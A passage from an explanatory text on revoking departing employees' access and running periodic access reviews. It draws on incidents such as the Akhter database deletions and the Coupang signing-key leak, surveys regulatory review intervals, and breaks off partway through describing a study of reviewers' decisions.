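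A trader who had never worked in the middle office could have entered the false provisions, because the computer system did not stop traders from entering them. The false provisions look most like a case of leftover access because the bank meant only trading assistants, who belonged to the middle office, to enter provisions.

In its first account, reported by HuffPost (2008) in January, the bank said Kerviel had used other employees' access codes. By May the inspectors had found no case in which he used another person's ID without that person's knowledge, which leaves open the possibility that someone helped him. Seven of the nine false provisions were under the ID of his trading assistant, who also entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The inspectors suspected collusion, but they could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts.

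The bank stressed that Kerviel's years in the middle office had taught him its control procedures, according to the French finance minister's report, *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008). His methods fit this explanation. He chose trades that the other party would not have to confirm until much later, then cancelled them before anyone checked. He knew the bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he removed them before then. But the bank had an interest in emphasizing his expertise, since the alternative explanation was that its controls were poor.

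France's banking regulator put much more weight on those controls. It reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million in a decision published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008). It found that all the traders on Kerviel's desk, Delta One, had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades. The bank already had a project to stop traders from entering trades themselves, but it was not due to reach Delta One until 2008. The regulator said this delay allowed Kerviel to create, change and delete the fictitious trades.

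His access was therefore too broad for his job, and so was his colleagues'. A correct transfer would have removed his middle-office permissions but still given him the standard access of a Delta One trader, which was enough to enter fictitious trades. Comparing his access with the rest of the desk's would not have exposed the problem either, because they had the same rights.

Narrower access for all the desk's traders would have stopped Kerviel from entering the trades from his own account, but it would not have stopped entries from the assistant's account, because entering trades was part of an assistant's job. Stopping those entries required an assistant who was willing to challenge the trader, and the regulator found that the assistants lacked the necessary independence in practice. The inspectors also found 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, any of which might have exposed it if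 someone had investigated further.

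## Removing access when someone leaves

When an employee leaves, IT can remove all their access without deciding which permissions to keep, and the personnel department knows the departure date because it has to arrange the final pay. The hard part is finding everything the person can still use, some of which may not be under their name.

### The steps and their order

Suppose Nadia, who maintains the website of Tom's insurance company, resigns, and her last day ends at 5 p.m. on a Friday. The personnel department should tell IT the date and time as soon as it knows them, and say who will take over her work. Some organizations automate this notice. At one university that Bauer and colleagues visited, the swipe-card system uses the registrar's records to remove people's access when they leave.

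At 5 p.m. IT disables Nadia's central login, the account that opens most of the company's systems. IT does this first because it shuts her out of many systems at once. IT should not delete the account yet, because deleting it could destroy files her colleagues need and would be hard to undo if the personnel department had sent the wrong name.

IT then ends her open sessions by canceling her login tokens. When Nadia logs in to a system, it gives her browser a token, a piece of data that proves she has logged in, so that she doesn't have to type her password for every page. Some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether the account is still active. If a token lasts 12 hours and Nadia logged in at 4 p.m., she could keep using the system from home until 4 a.m., eleven hours after IT disabled her login.

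Next, IT deals with access that the central login doesn't control. Nadia has a separate website hosting account that her team bought on a company credit card. She and four colleagues share the password for an online design program. Her laptop also stores a key for the payment service, a long secret code that the website's software uses instead of a password.

IT can close the hosting account in a minute. When it changes the shared password, it has to tell the four colleagues the new one. Replacing the key takes longest, because someone has to create a new key and install it in every program that uses the old one. If they cancel the old key too early, the website stops taking payments. So this work is easy to postpone, especially when Nadia has left on good terms.

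| Once IT has | Nadia can still use |
|---|---|
| Disabled the central login | Open sessions, the hosting account, the shared password and the key |
| Ended her open sessions | The hosting account, the shared password and the key |
| Closed the hosting account | The shared password and the key |
| Replaced the password and the key | Company files on any laptop she has not returned |

Finally, someone looks up Nadia's account in each system, tests whether the old key still works, and records the result. This is safer than relying on a completed request form, which shows only that an administrator reported doing the work.

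When someone leaves, the company also needs to give their folders a new owner. A file-server administrator told Bauer and colleagues that he sometimes sends people to a folder's owner for approval and then hears that the owner has left. He then has to find out who is in charge of the folder before he can grant or remove anyone's access.

### When an organization dismisses someone

An employee who resigns usually works through a notice period and needs access until it ends. A dismissed employee often has no work left to do once they are told. They may also be angry, and they know their access will end soon. Even a short delay is risky, so IT should disable their access just before or during the meeting where the manager tells them.

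If IT removes access early, the employee may learn of the dismissal from a failed login, which is unkind, but good timing can usually prevent this. If the manager postpones the meeting, IT can restore the login in a few minutes, but it may not be able to restore a database that an employee deletes before losing access.

IT can only remove access in time if someone tells it about the dismissal beforehand, in confidence. One administrator in the interviews asks managers to report departures in advance so that he can schedule the changes. Keeping the dismissal confidential is harder when the person leaving is an administrator, who might see the request or work beside the colleague who has to carry it out. The company could ask someone outside the team to remove the access instead.

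### The Akhter brothers at Opexus

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington, D.C., company that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and hosted data for some of them. Court documents don't name the company, but The Washington Times (2025), citing Bloomberg, identifies it as Opexus. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. According to the US Department of Justice press release *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*, the company discovered Sohaib's conviction and fired both brothers in one online meeting on February 18, 2025.

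The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

- **4:50 p.m.** Sohaib's Windows account stopped working. His VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to reach the company's network from outside, was also off.
- **4:55 p.m.** Sohaib tried to enter the network and failed. Muneeb got in and told his brother that he was still connected.
- **4:56 p.m.** Muneeb blocked other users from changing an agency's database, then deleted it.
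- **4:58 p.m.** He deleted a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security.
- **5:52 p.m.** By now he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds.

The company removed one brother's access on time but left Muneeb's in place, and the indictment does not explain why. The company may have failed to disable his login, or it may have disabled the login but left a session open. His remark that he was still connected fits either explanation.

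The Australian government's rule that organizations remove access on the day the need ends would not have been strict enough here. The company could have complied by cutting Muneeb off at 6 p.m. and still lost every database. The Washington Times reports that the deletions started during the meeting. If that is right, even removing access at the end of the meeting would have been too late.

Muneeb also still had his company laptop. According to the indictment, he copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from the laptop to a USB drive between 6:22 and 6:28 p.m. Disabling his network account could not have protected files already on the laptop. The company would have needed to lock the machine remotely or collect it. Three days later, someone wiped both brothers' laptops by reinstalling the operating systems.

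Many of the deleted databases held investigative files or records of requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government documents. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all requests received from February 14 to 18. Another agency lost its request records from February 18 to March 18.

Prosecutors also accused Muneeb of taking about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network and using them to enter hundreds of people's email accounts. Removing access faster might not have prevented this. The indictment gives no date for the copying, but it alleges that Sohaib trafficked in a password from the EEOC's system on about February 1, more than two weeks before the company fired them.

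Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud on April 15, 2026. On May 7 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court had set Sohaib's sentencing for September 9. The US Department of Justice's case page, *United States vs Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

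### The signing key at Coupang

A former engineer at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, accessed the data of tens of millions of people without needing a working employee account. The engineer had helped build the system that checks customers' logins and had taken a signing key from it.

A signing key is a secret code that a company's software uses to mark its login tokens as genuine. When a customer enters the right password, the software issues a token signed with the key. Other parts of the website check the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who has the key can therefore make a token for any customer.

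Disabling the engineer's own login could not stop this. Coupang had to replace the key and make its systems reject tokens signed with the old one. Replacing a key this way may force customers to log in again.

South Korea's science ministry published the findings of a joint investigation on February 10, 2026. As reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Data Leak of Around 33.67 Million Records*, the investigators found that Coupang lacked adequate procedures for replacing a signing key when the employee responsible for it left, and that the server controlling access to the website did not properly check whether a token had come from a normal login. A proper check might have stopped the forged tokens even with the old key still in use.

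The ministry said the engineer left in November 2024, according to The Star's *South Korea blames Coupang data breach on management failure, not sophisticated attack* (2026). The country's privacy regulator said it was December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Coupang Hit with Record Fine*. SBS Star's *PIPC Imposes Record Fine of Up to 625 Billion Won on Coupang* reports that the leak lasted from April to November 2025, so the key still worked nearly a year after the engineer left.

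Coupang did not notice the leak until a customer reported a suspicious e-mail on November 16, 2025. According to Digital Today, the company told the authorities three days later that 4,536 accounts were involved. Investigators who visited the company found that the leak involved more than 30 million accounts.

The regulator later counted about 37.5 million people, including 33.22 million members and at least 4.33 million others whose details appeared in customers' delivery addresses. Coupang's *Response to the JIT Report regarding the November 2025 data incident* agrees that the former employee accessed more than 33 million accounts and 2,609 apartment building entry codes, but says the person kept data from only about 3,000 accounts.

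That smaller number is hard to check. The investigators found that the engineer had written software that could send the data to a server abroad, but no records remained to show whether it had done so.

The regulator also criticized how broad access had been before the engineer left. Coupang's key management system let people view signing keys in readable form even when their work didn't require it. The ministry's investigators found that a current developer had a signing key on a laptop, against the company's rules. If employees can copy a key, the company has to know which ones can and replace the key whenever one of them leaves.

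In June 2026 the regulator fined Coupang a record 624.7 billion won (about $409 million), of which 423.6 billion won was for the leak and the rest was for collecting data without consent (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). In July a consumer committee decided that Coupang should pay 100,000 won each to 50 people who had applied together (Jung, 2026, *Coupang ordered to pay data leak victims $70 each*).

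Coupang said on October 8 that it had filed two lawsuits against the fines, according to The News International's *Coupang files lawsuits to contest record $462 million South Korean data breach* (2026). On November 5 a Seoul court ruled against the company over the 423 billion won fine. The Korea Times' *Court rejects injunction lawsuit by Coupang over data breach-related fine* (2026) calls the case an "injunction lawsuit" but also says the court saw no need to nullify the fine, so it is unclear whether the court refused to suspend the fine temporarily or rejected the challenge itself.

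### A former employee's login at Memorial Healthcare System

Memorial Healthcare System runs six hospitals in South Florida, and staff at affiliated doctors' offices could view its patients' records. Someone used the login of a former employee of one of these offices every day from April 2011 to April 2012. Memorial paid $5.5 million to settle potential violations of US health privacy rules, according to the US health department's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017).

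The department said in a statement quoted by Healthcare Dive that this login affected 80,000 people. The settlement also covered other misuse. According to *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, Memorial first reported improper access by two of its own employees in April 2012. It then found 12 users at affiliated offices whose access may have affected another 105,646 people.

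The total was 115,143 people. JD Supra's *Want to Know Why Memorial Healthcare Systems Is Paying HHS OCR* links the security failures to identity theft and fraudulent tax returns. It does not trace those crimes to the former employee's login in particular, so it does not support attributing all of them to the one account left open.

Memorial had written policies on access, but the department faulted it for not implementing procedures for reviewing, changing and ending people's access. An employee's resignation from a separate doctors' office would not normally appear in Memorial's personnel records, so Memorial probably depended on the office to report it. The office had little reason to remember, since an open login at the hospital did not harm the office.

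Memorial could have found this account by asking each office for a list of current staff and comparing it with the active logins. A search for unused accounts would have missed it because somebody was using it every day. The department also faulted Memorial for not regularly reviewing records of system activity.

### How often former employees attack

These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Bauer and colleagues cite an older study of 49 insider attacks, meaning attacks by people who have or once had legitimate access. It found that 59% of the attackers were former employees and that 43% still had authorized access at the time.

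On their own, the two percentages are weak evidence that organizations fail to close leavers' accounts, because the 43% with authorized access are a share of all 49 attackers, including those who had not left. About 29 of the attackers were former employees and 20 were not, while about 21 had authorized access. Those 21 could all have been former employees, or they could have been the 20 others and only one former employee.

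Bauer and colleagues also cite a related study of 23 insider attacks, 78% of which were carried out by authorized users with active accounts. The gap between 78% and 43% may reflect different definitions, but the result also seems to depend heavily on which attacks researchers collect.

Neither study shows how likely a particular leaver is to attack, because researchers would also need to know how many people left without attacking anyone. If the organizations hit by the 29 attacks from former employees had lost 29,000 employees in total over the same period, the risk would be one in 1,000. If they had lost 2.9 million, it would be one in 100,000, but the sample of attacks would look the same. A sample also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, and the one at Coupang might have gone on longer if a customer had not complained.

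CloudEagle's 2025 survey is more recent, but its ambiguous 48% figure concerns former employees' accounts left open, not attacks. Most of those former employees may never try to use their accounts.

An organization can get better figures from its own records. A person who has left needs no access, so any they still have is excess. The organization can search every system for the accounts of everyone who left last year, then count those still open and those used after the person left. This would show how often removal fails, but estimating how often an attack follows would take records from many organizations.

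### Why organizations miss access they should remove

That count, like the leaver process, can cover only the systems the organization knows about, the departures it has recorded, and the access it can connect to a person.

Many organizations lack a complete list of each person's accounts. One administrator told Bauer and colleagues that under his organization's old system, a single change could require him to add or remove a person in as many as ten databases. If he got each of ten removals right 98% of the time, and his mistakes were independent, he would miss at least one database for about 18% of leavers. Connecting systems to the central login would reduce the number of separate removals. For systems that aren't connected, someone has to record each account when it is created, because by the time Nadia leaves, her team may have forgotten that it opened an account with the hosting firm.

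Contractors, students and partner organizations' staff may never appear in the personnel system, so their departure doesn't trigger the removal of their access. The same administrator enters a start and end date for temporary staff, and their access stops automatically. He said this works well, although managers occasionally forget to tell him when plans change, and someone loses access too early. End dates would also have suited Memorial's affiliated offices. If each login had expired every three months unless the office renewed it, someone there would have had to confirm that the employee still worked for them, though a careless office might have renewed the whole list without checking.

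Shared passwords and keys are harder to trace because they often aren't assigned to a named person. Two administrators in the interviews managed laboratories where everyone used the same door code and could pass it on. They changed the codes once a term and e-mailed the new ones to the current occupants. A student who left in the second week could still open the door until the end of term, but the administrators didn't have to know who had left or who had shared the code.

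A company can replace its keys on a schedule in the same way, but someone who leaves with a key to millions of customers' data could do great damage before the next replacement. For such a key, the company should keep a list of everyone who can read it and replace it whenever one of them leaves. Storing the key so that software can use it but no employee can copy it is safer still. A periodic access review can find leavers' accounts that were missed earlier, but a reviewer who sees only named accounts will not find a copied key.

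## Planning and running a periodic access review

In an access review, a responsible person goes through the permissions people hold and decides whether to keep or revoke each one. The review gives the organization another chance to find access it should have removed when someone changed roles or left. Much of the work is compiling a complete list of permissions beforehand and carrying out the removals afterward, and careful reviewing can't make up for a failure in either.

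### Listing the accounts

Suppose Tom's insurance company reviews the system it uses to pay claims. The review team first exports every account and permission and matches the accounts with the personnel records. Of the 180 accounts, current employees hold 164, contractors hold six, and software uses five. Three belong to people who have left, and nobody can explain the other two.

If the team had started with a list of employees and looked up each person's access, it would have missed the other 16 accounts. It can close the three leavers' accounts immediately, but it should check the activity on the two unexplained accounts before disabling them, because one may run the nightly payments.

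The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets security rules for organizations that handle payment card data. The access reviews it requires must include suppliers' accounts and accounts on outside cloud services, which are easy to leave out.

### Reviewing everything or only the riskiest access

After the team has dealt with leavers' accounts and unexplained ones, 175 accounts remain, with 2,500 permissions between them. SecurityWeek's *Your Line of Business Hates Access Certifications* argues against sending managers a list like this. It compares the task to checking every ticket in a theater during the film, when it would be quicker to check only the four people who are obviously too young to be there. Managers who have to check everything take shortcuts and approve everyone. The review finishes on time and may satisfy the auditor,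 but it doesn't reduce the risk.

The article proposes giving each permission a risk score and listing the highest scores first. A permission might score highly because it gives access to very sensitive data, because nobody has used the account for a year, or because someone has used it in an unusual way.

A risk score for each permission can miss a risk that comes from a combination of permissions. Adding suppliers and approving payments might each get a middling score, so a review of only the riskiest permissions would skip both. *Rethinking User Access Certifications* (Schira, 2018), an article for ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, points out that software can now search several systems for these conflicts. This helps, provided someone has specified which permissions conflict.

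Schira also suggests reviewing all access, but some of it more often. For example, a company could review high-risk permissions to carry out transactions every quarter and read-only access once a year. If 400 of the insurer's 2,500 permissions are high-risk, reviewers would make 3,700 decisions a year, compared with 10,000 if they reviewed everything quarterly.

This seems a better compromise than ignoring the lower-risk permissions altogether, but read-only access is not always low-risk. The British tax employee whose disks disappeared in the post needed only read access to copy the records of 25 million people.

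### Line manager or system owner

Managers and system owners will notice different mistakes. Tom's manager knows what work he does and can see all his permissions together, while the owner of the claims payment system knows what each permission does and who has it. Ruth's manager might realize that she can both order goods and enter the invoices for them, even though the permissions are in different systems. The owner of the purchasing system would see only that she can place orders, but would notice someone in marketing who can approve payments. That person's own manager might not recognize the permission's name.

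If managers and system owners both reviewed every permission, the work would double from 2,500 decisions to 5,000. The analyst firm KuppingerCole recommends involving system owners selectively alongside managers. If system owners check only the 400 high-risk permissions, the total is 2,900.

The PCI Security Standards Council suggests another way to divide the work, in which a direct manager reviews the team's access monthly and a senior manager reviews the larger group's access quarterly. The council does not require this. Monthly reviews could take up a lot of a manager's time. A senior manager may also know less about each person's work, so the quarterly review could be weaker than the monthly one.

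Nobody should make the final decision about their own access. A manager's permissions should be reviewed by the manager above them. Someone other than the system's administrator should also check that the exported list is complete, because an administrator could leave their own account off it.

### Evidence for the reviewer

Suppose the list shows only that Tom has a permission called CLM_PAY_A2. It would be more useful if it showed that the permission lets him approve claim payments of up to $10,000, that his former manager requested it three years ago, and that he last used it in March. It could also show how many of his current colleagues have it.

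KuppingerCole recommends consistent names and understandable descriptions for permissions, so that managers can make informed decisions instead of approving everything without reading it. The company should write these descriptions before the review starts, so that the system's owner doesn't have to explain to each manager what CLM_PAY_A2 means.

The reviewer also needs more choices than "keep" and "remove". If Tom is still helping his old team, his manager should be able to let him keep a permission until a set date. A reviewer who no longer supervises him should be able to pass the decision to someone who does. Otherwise, that reviewer has to guess or ignore the request.

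People may change jobs during a review, so each permission list and each decision needs a time stamp. If a manager revokes an employee's permission on May 3 using a list from April 1, IT should check whether the employee changed jobs between those dates.

### When a reviewer does not answer

Suppose the insurer's reviewers confirm 2,250 permissions, revoke 150, and don't answer about the other 100. The company should have decided before the review what to do with the unanswered ones.

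An organization has to decide what happens to permissions when a manager doesn't respond to a review. Keeping them avoids interrupting anyone's work, but managers can then ignore the review without consequences, and the final report may list permissions as confirmed when nobody looked at them. Removing them gives managers a reason to reply, but an employee could lose access to a payment system they need because their manager was on vacation.

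The standards favor taking some action when a reviewer doesn't respond. PCI DSS requires management to acknowledge that access remains appropriate, and silence probably doesn't count as an acknowledgement. Under NIST's guidance, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Review of User Privileges*, organizations should take corrective action if they cannot confirm that a privilege is still needed. The Australian government goes further and limits unconfirmed privileged access to 12 months.

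If a reviewer doesn't respond, a sensible procedure is to send a reminder, then ask the reviewer's manager, and suspend the permission if neither replies. IT can quickly restore a suspended permission if someone complains. IT might delete the permission after 30 days, but someone who needs it only once a year may not have noticed the suspension by then.

Accounts used by software and accounts reserved for emergencies need a different rule. A program can't ask IT to restore its access, and people may not discover that an emergency account has stopped working until they need it. The company should name a second reviewer for these accounts and get an answer before suspending any of them.

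### Carrying out the removals and checking them

The reviewers decided to revoke 150 permissions, but their decisions don't by themselves change anything in the system. Some review software can remove a permission itself. In other cases, the software sends a request to an administrator, who removes the permission by hand.

After the deadline, the insurer's team exports the permissions again and compares the new list with the reviewers' decisions. It finds that 14 of the 150 permissions that should have been removed are still there. Administrators never removed eight of them. They did remove the other six, but each was part of a role, and the software that assigns roles restored them overnight. The administrators had correctly marked those six requests as done, so only a second export could reveal the problem. To fix it, the company has to take the permissions out of the role or take the role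 away from the people who don't need it.

The PCI DSS test of access reviews does not explicitly require the assessor to check removals against the current access lists. The assessor examines the policies and documented results and interviews the staff responsible. For employees who have left, the assessor must compare a list of leavers with the current access lists. In another test, the assessor compares people's privileges with the documented approvals, which might expose a failed removal if the company updates the approvals after each review. A company that wants to know whether its removals worked should therefore check the lists itself.

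The results can also help find the cause of the excess. Schira recommends tracking the share of permissions that reviewers removed, which is the revocation rate, and the share of users who lost at least one. The insurer's revocation rate is 150 out of 2,500, or 6%. The share of users depends on how the removals are distributed:

| Who lost the 150 permissions | Users affected | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
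| 150 people lost one each | 86% | One permission that too many people received |
| 10 people lost 15 each | 6% | Missed departures or badly handled transfers |

In the first case, the company should look for a role that is too broad. In the second, it should find out why nobody reported those ten people's changes. It should separately count the permissions that IT suspended because nobody answered, since no reviewer judged them to be excess.

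### Fixed dates or triggers

A review on a fixed date is easy to plan for and to prove to an auditor, but a manager may have to make hundreds of decisions in the same week. A company can instead review someone's access when something changes. KuppingerCole gives job changes, reorganizations and security incidents as examples. The manager then gets a short list, and after a job change, people still remember what the old job involved.

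Triggers work only for events that the company records, so Ruth's three-month project would not have prompted a review.

Schira proposes combining the two, so that the company reviews access when it changes and leaves the rest for a fixed date. This spreads out the work but can create long gaps between reviews. Suppose the insurer holds its fixed reviews in June and December, and Tom's transfer triggers a review in January. If the insurer skips him in June because of the January review, he will go eleven months without one. That would be acceptable under a yearly rule but not under a six-monthly one.

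### What the rules require

Among the main rules, PCI DSS sets the shortest fixed review interval for ordinary staff accounts. It requires organizations to review all user accounts and their privileges at least every six months, correct anything inappropriate, and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. For software accounts, organizations set the interval through a documented risk analysis. Both requirements were only best practice until March 31, 2025.

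New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.7, originally required them to review access privileges "periodically", according to a summary from the New York State Bar Association (NYSBA). The state published amendments on November 1, 2023, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023). The amended text, *Access privileges and management* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires companies to review all user access at least once a year and to remove or disable any that is no longer necessary.

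*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets detailed standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Union's law on computer risks at financial firms. Firms must update access rights whenever changes are necessary, at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions and at least once a year for others. To know whether anything needs updating, they have to check. Some firms qualify for simplified rules, which require periodic reviews but set no interval.

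HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is less specific. Its security rule calls for policies to "establish, document, review, and modify" users' access, according to Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Security Regulations*, but this provision doesn't say how often to review it. The provision was still listed as "addressable" in February 2026 in CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Subpart C of Part 164*. An organization must implement an addressable measure unless it considers the measure unreasonable in its situation, in which case it must document why and use an equivalent one if that is reasonable, according to SafetyCulture's *HIPAA 45 CFR Part 164 Security and Privacy Assessment*. Memorial Healthcare System's settlement was partly over its failure to implement procedures for reviewing access.

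NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, has separate controls for reviewing accounts and reviewing their privileges. Under AC-2, reproduced by Open Security Architecture, an organization reviews whether accounts comply with its own account management requirements. Under AC-6(7), quoted in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege*, it checks whether chosen groups of users still need their privileges, and reassigns or removes privileges where necessary. AC-6(7) is part of NIST's moderate and high security baselines. An organization that applied only AC-2 could confirm that Ruth's account was properly approved and still belonged to her without checking whether she still needed to edit bank details.

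NIST lets each organization set the interval for both controls. The US Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025), for instance, combines NIST's controls with values the department chose.

Organizations can have their security management certified against ISO 27001, an international standard with a companion guide, ISO 27002. Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* matches NIST's AC-2 to three controls in ISO 27002. One of them, 5.18, covers access rights and requires organizations to review them under their own access policy. Neither NIST nor ISO sets a number of months between reviews.

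The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't mention quarterly access reviews, although people often cite it as the reason for them. Section 404 requires a listed company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. Companies choose those controls, and many include access reviews because someone with the wrong permissions could alter the accounts. Once a company has told its auditor that it relies on a quarterly review, missing one can become an audit problem.

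| Rule | What to review | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | All user accounts, including suppliers' | 6 months |
| | Software accounts | Set through a risk analysis |
| New York 23 NYCRR 500.7 | All user access | 12 months |
| DORA technical standards | Access to systems for critical or important functions | 6 months |
| | Access to other systems | 12 months |
| HIPAA | Access to electronic health information | None stated |
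| NIST AC-2 and AC-6(7) | Accounts, and the privileges of chosen groups | Set by the organization |
| ISO 27001 | Access rights | Set by the organization |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No access review mentioned | None stated |

A company subject to several of these rules can review each system at the strictest interval that applies to that system, instead of using one interval for the whole company. A New York insurer that takes card payments could review its card systems every six months and the others once a year. Schira's suggestion to review read-only access yearly would meet New York's rule, but not the current PCI DSS for access within its scope. It would meet the EU's rules only for systems that don't support critical or important functions.

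### Whether automation makes reviews less useful

Access reviews became common when administrators worked from paper forms. They granted access after receiving an approved form and removed it when the personnel department sent another. If the second form went missing, the access stayed. Schira writes that reviews of such systems commonly found accounts belonging to former employees and permissions left over from earlier jobs.

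Schira argues that where software grants and removes access automatically, reviewers find much less, and the reviews may not be worth the effort. The software continually checks for people who shouldn't have access, so it partly replaces the review. Companies can focus managers' time on systems where people still change access by hand, and can review less often if few permissions need to change.

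The argument is reasonable for the errors that automation prevents. But the software can't detect when a role or a personnel record is wrong, and it can't remove access from a system it isn't connected to, such as Nadia's website hosting account.

An automated process can also stop without anyone noticing. Suppose the nightly transfer of personnel changes fails after a software update. New employees complain when they can't log in, so IT creates their accounts by hand. Nobody complains about keeping old access, so IT may assume that no one has changed jobs or left that week. Until someone repairs the transfer, everyone who does so keeps too much access, whereas a form forgotten by an administrator affects only one person.

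Schira recognizes part of this problem and recommends controlling changes to the software, limiting who can make them, and keeping its data accurate. Schira also warns that a falling revocation rate may mean either that people have only the access they need or that reviewers are tired. A company should therefore be cautious about holding fewer reviews just because the last one removed little.

With automation, organizations should probably change what people review rather than stop reviewing. Suppose 100 claims handlers each get the same 12 permissions through a role. If managers reviewed every person's permissions separately, they would make 1,200 decisions, most of them identical. Someone who understands the work could instead check the 12 permissions once, then confirm that the right 100 people have the role. KuppingerCole finds that many organizations create roles but rarely reduce, split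 or retire them, so the roles themselves need review.

The company should also test the software, for example by looking up the access that 20 people who recently left or changed jobs still have in each system. Permissions granted to individuals would still need a normal review. A company that handles card payments would also have to show its assessor that checking roles covers every user's access.

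### Untested software at Morgan Stanley

Employees of Morgan Stanley's American brokerage business could see customers' confidential information through two internal web portals. The firm relied on software to limit what each employee could see. According to the SEC (2016), the US securities regulator, the firm had no effective software of this kind for more than ten years. It also did not audit or test the software it had, or monitor how employees used the portals.

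Between 2011 and 2014, an employee named Galen Marsh transferred data on about 730,000 accounts to a server at his home. The accounts belonged to about 330,000 households, according to the regulator's order, which NYU Law's *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* quotes. The data included names, addresses, account balances and investments. Someone outside the firm probably then hacked the server, and part of the data appeared online with offers to sell more.

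An ordinary access review might not have found the problem. If Marsh needed the portals to serve his own customers, a reviewer would have been right to confirm his access to them. But the portals let him see more than he needed. To discover this, someone had to log in as an ordinary employee and try to open records that the employee had no business reason to see.

Morgan Stanley agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the findings. A court sentenced Marsh to 36 months of probation and ordered him to pay $600,000 in restitution.

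In December 2024 the firm agreed to pay another $15 million over four financial advisers who had stolen millions of dollars from customers, according to the SEC (2024). That case concerned supervision and payment monitoring, not excess permissions, but it also involved an untested system. The firm expected its software to detect certain suspicious transfers it wasn't designed to detect, and for five years did not test whether it could.

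### What reviewers never get to decide

A review can fail even if every decision is correct. An organization may never hold the review its written policy requires. It may also hold the review but omit some systems, or record the reviewers' decisions without carrying them out.

These failures add up. Suppose the insurer has 500 excess permissions across all its systems. Its review covers systems containing 400 of them, because no one told the review team about the other systems. Reviewers respond to about 360 of the 400 and correctly choose to revoke them all. Administrators then carry out 90% of those removals, or about 324. The detection rate, the share of excess permissions that the review removes, is only about 65%.

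If the company also removed permissions when reviewers didn't answer, IT would have 400 removals to make. At the same 90% success rate, it would complete 360, and the detection rate would rise to 72%. However, this policy would also remove any needed permissions that reviewers had ignored. Neither change would help with the 100 excess permissions in systems missing from the list. To find those systems, the company could compare the list with its software purchases and ask each department which systems it uses.

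## Whether reviewers remove the access they should

An access review fails when reviewers approve access that people no longer need, even if the organization lists every permission, follows up with every reviewer and carries out every removal. Researchers have trouble measuring how often this happens because real companies seldom know which permissions are unnecessary, and so cannot check whether the reviewers decided correctly.

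### Why the decisions are hard

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people about access reviews and identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. A large organization may have hundreds of thousands of permissions to check, many with names that mean nothing to the reviewer. Reviews repeatedly interrupt managers whose main job is something else, and people make mistakes when checking long, repetitive lists. Some access looks wrong but is justified, such as when someone is covering for a colleague on leave.

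Baumer and colleagues use the same list but replace "technical complexity" with "lack of knowledge". This seems a better description, because a manager can misunderstand a permission even in a simple system, and a large organization may have nobody left who understands it. They also describe how frequent reviews can lead to even more reviews. When managers ignore a review, it fails, so some organizations that need only one a year hold four in the hope that at least one succeeds, but managers may ignore the extra reviews too.

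Jaferian and colleagues concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the employee, the employee's job, their current access and how that access has changed. They designed a screen called AuthzMap around this information and compared it with two commercial review systems in a study with 340 participants and seven tasks. Participants worked faster with AuthzMap in five of the tasks. Their accuracy improved in one task and got worse in another. Jaferian's thesis from the same year, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports the same gains but gives the number of participants as 430.

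A display that speeds up reviews helps organizations handle more of them, and a reviewer who finishes early may have more patience for the difficult cases. But the test gives little reason to think that a better display makes decisions more accurate. With seven tasks, the one improvement and one decline in accuracy could easily both be due to chance.

### 71,464 decisions at one company

In *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (2021), Groll, Kern and colleagues looked for wrong decisions in a completed access review at a company that Kern describes as a large telecommunications provider. The company reviewed its employees' access every quarter. Groll's dissertation, *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management* (2025), reprints the study with the figures for one of these reviews, which covered 10,891 employees and 1,623 different permissions in 13 systems.

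| Decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| Undecided | 3,461 | 4.8% |

The 855 reviewers had an average of about 84 decisions each. The average reviewer approved 78 or 79 permissions, revoked one and left four unanswered. Some reviewers had only one decision to make, so others must have had many more than 84.

The researchers attribute the unanswered decisions to ordinary causes such as illness and technical problems. These decisions outnumbered removals by almost four to one. If the company had removed every permission that nobody confirmed, it would have removed 4,348 instead of 887. Its rule for unanswered requests could therefore have affected the result more than all the reviewers' decisions to remove permissions.

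### Predicting one reviewer's decision from the others'

Only one person reviewed each permission, so the researchers could not look for mistakes by comparing two people's answers. They adapted a method from crowd labelling, in which many people sort data, for instance by marking photographs of galaxies as spiral or elliptical. The method estimates what the other reviewers would have decided:

1. For each reviewer, a program builds a model from that person's own decisions. The model learns how the answers vary with facts about the employee and the permission, such as the employee's department.
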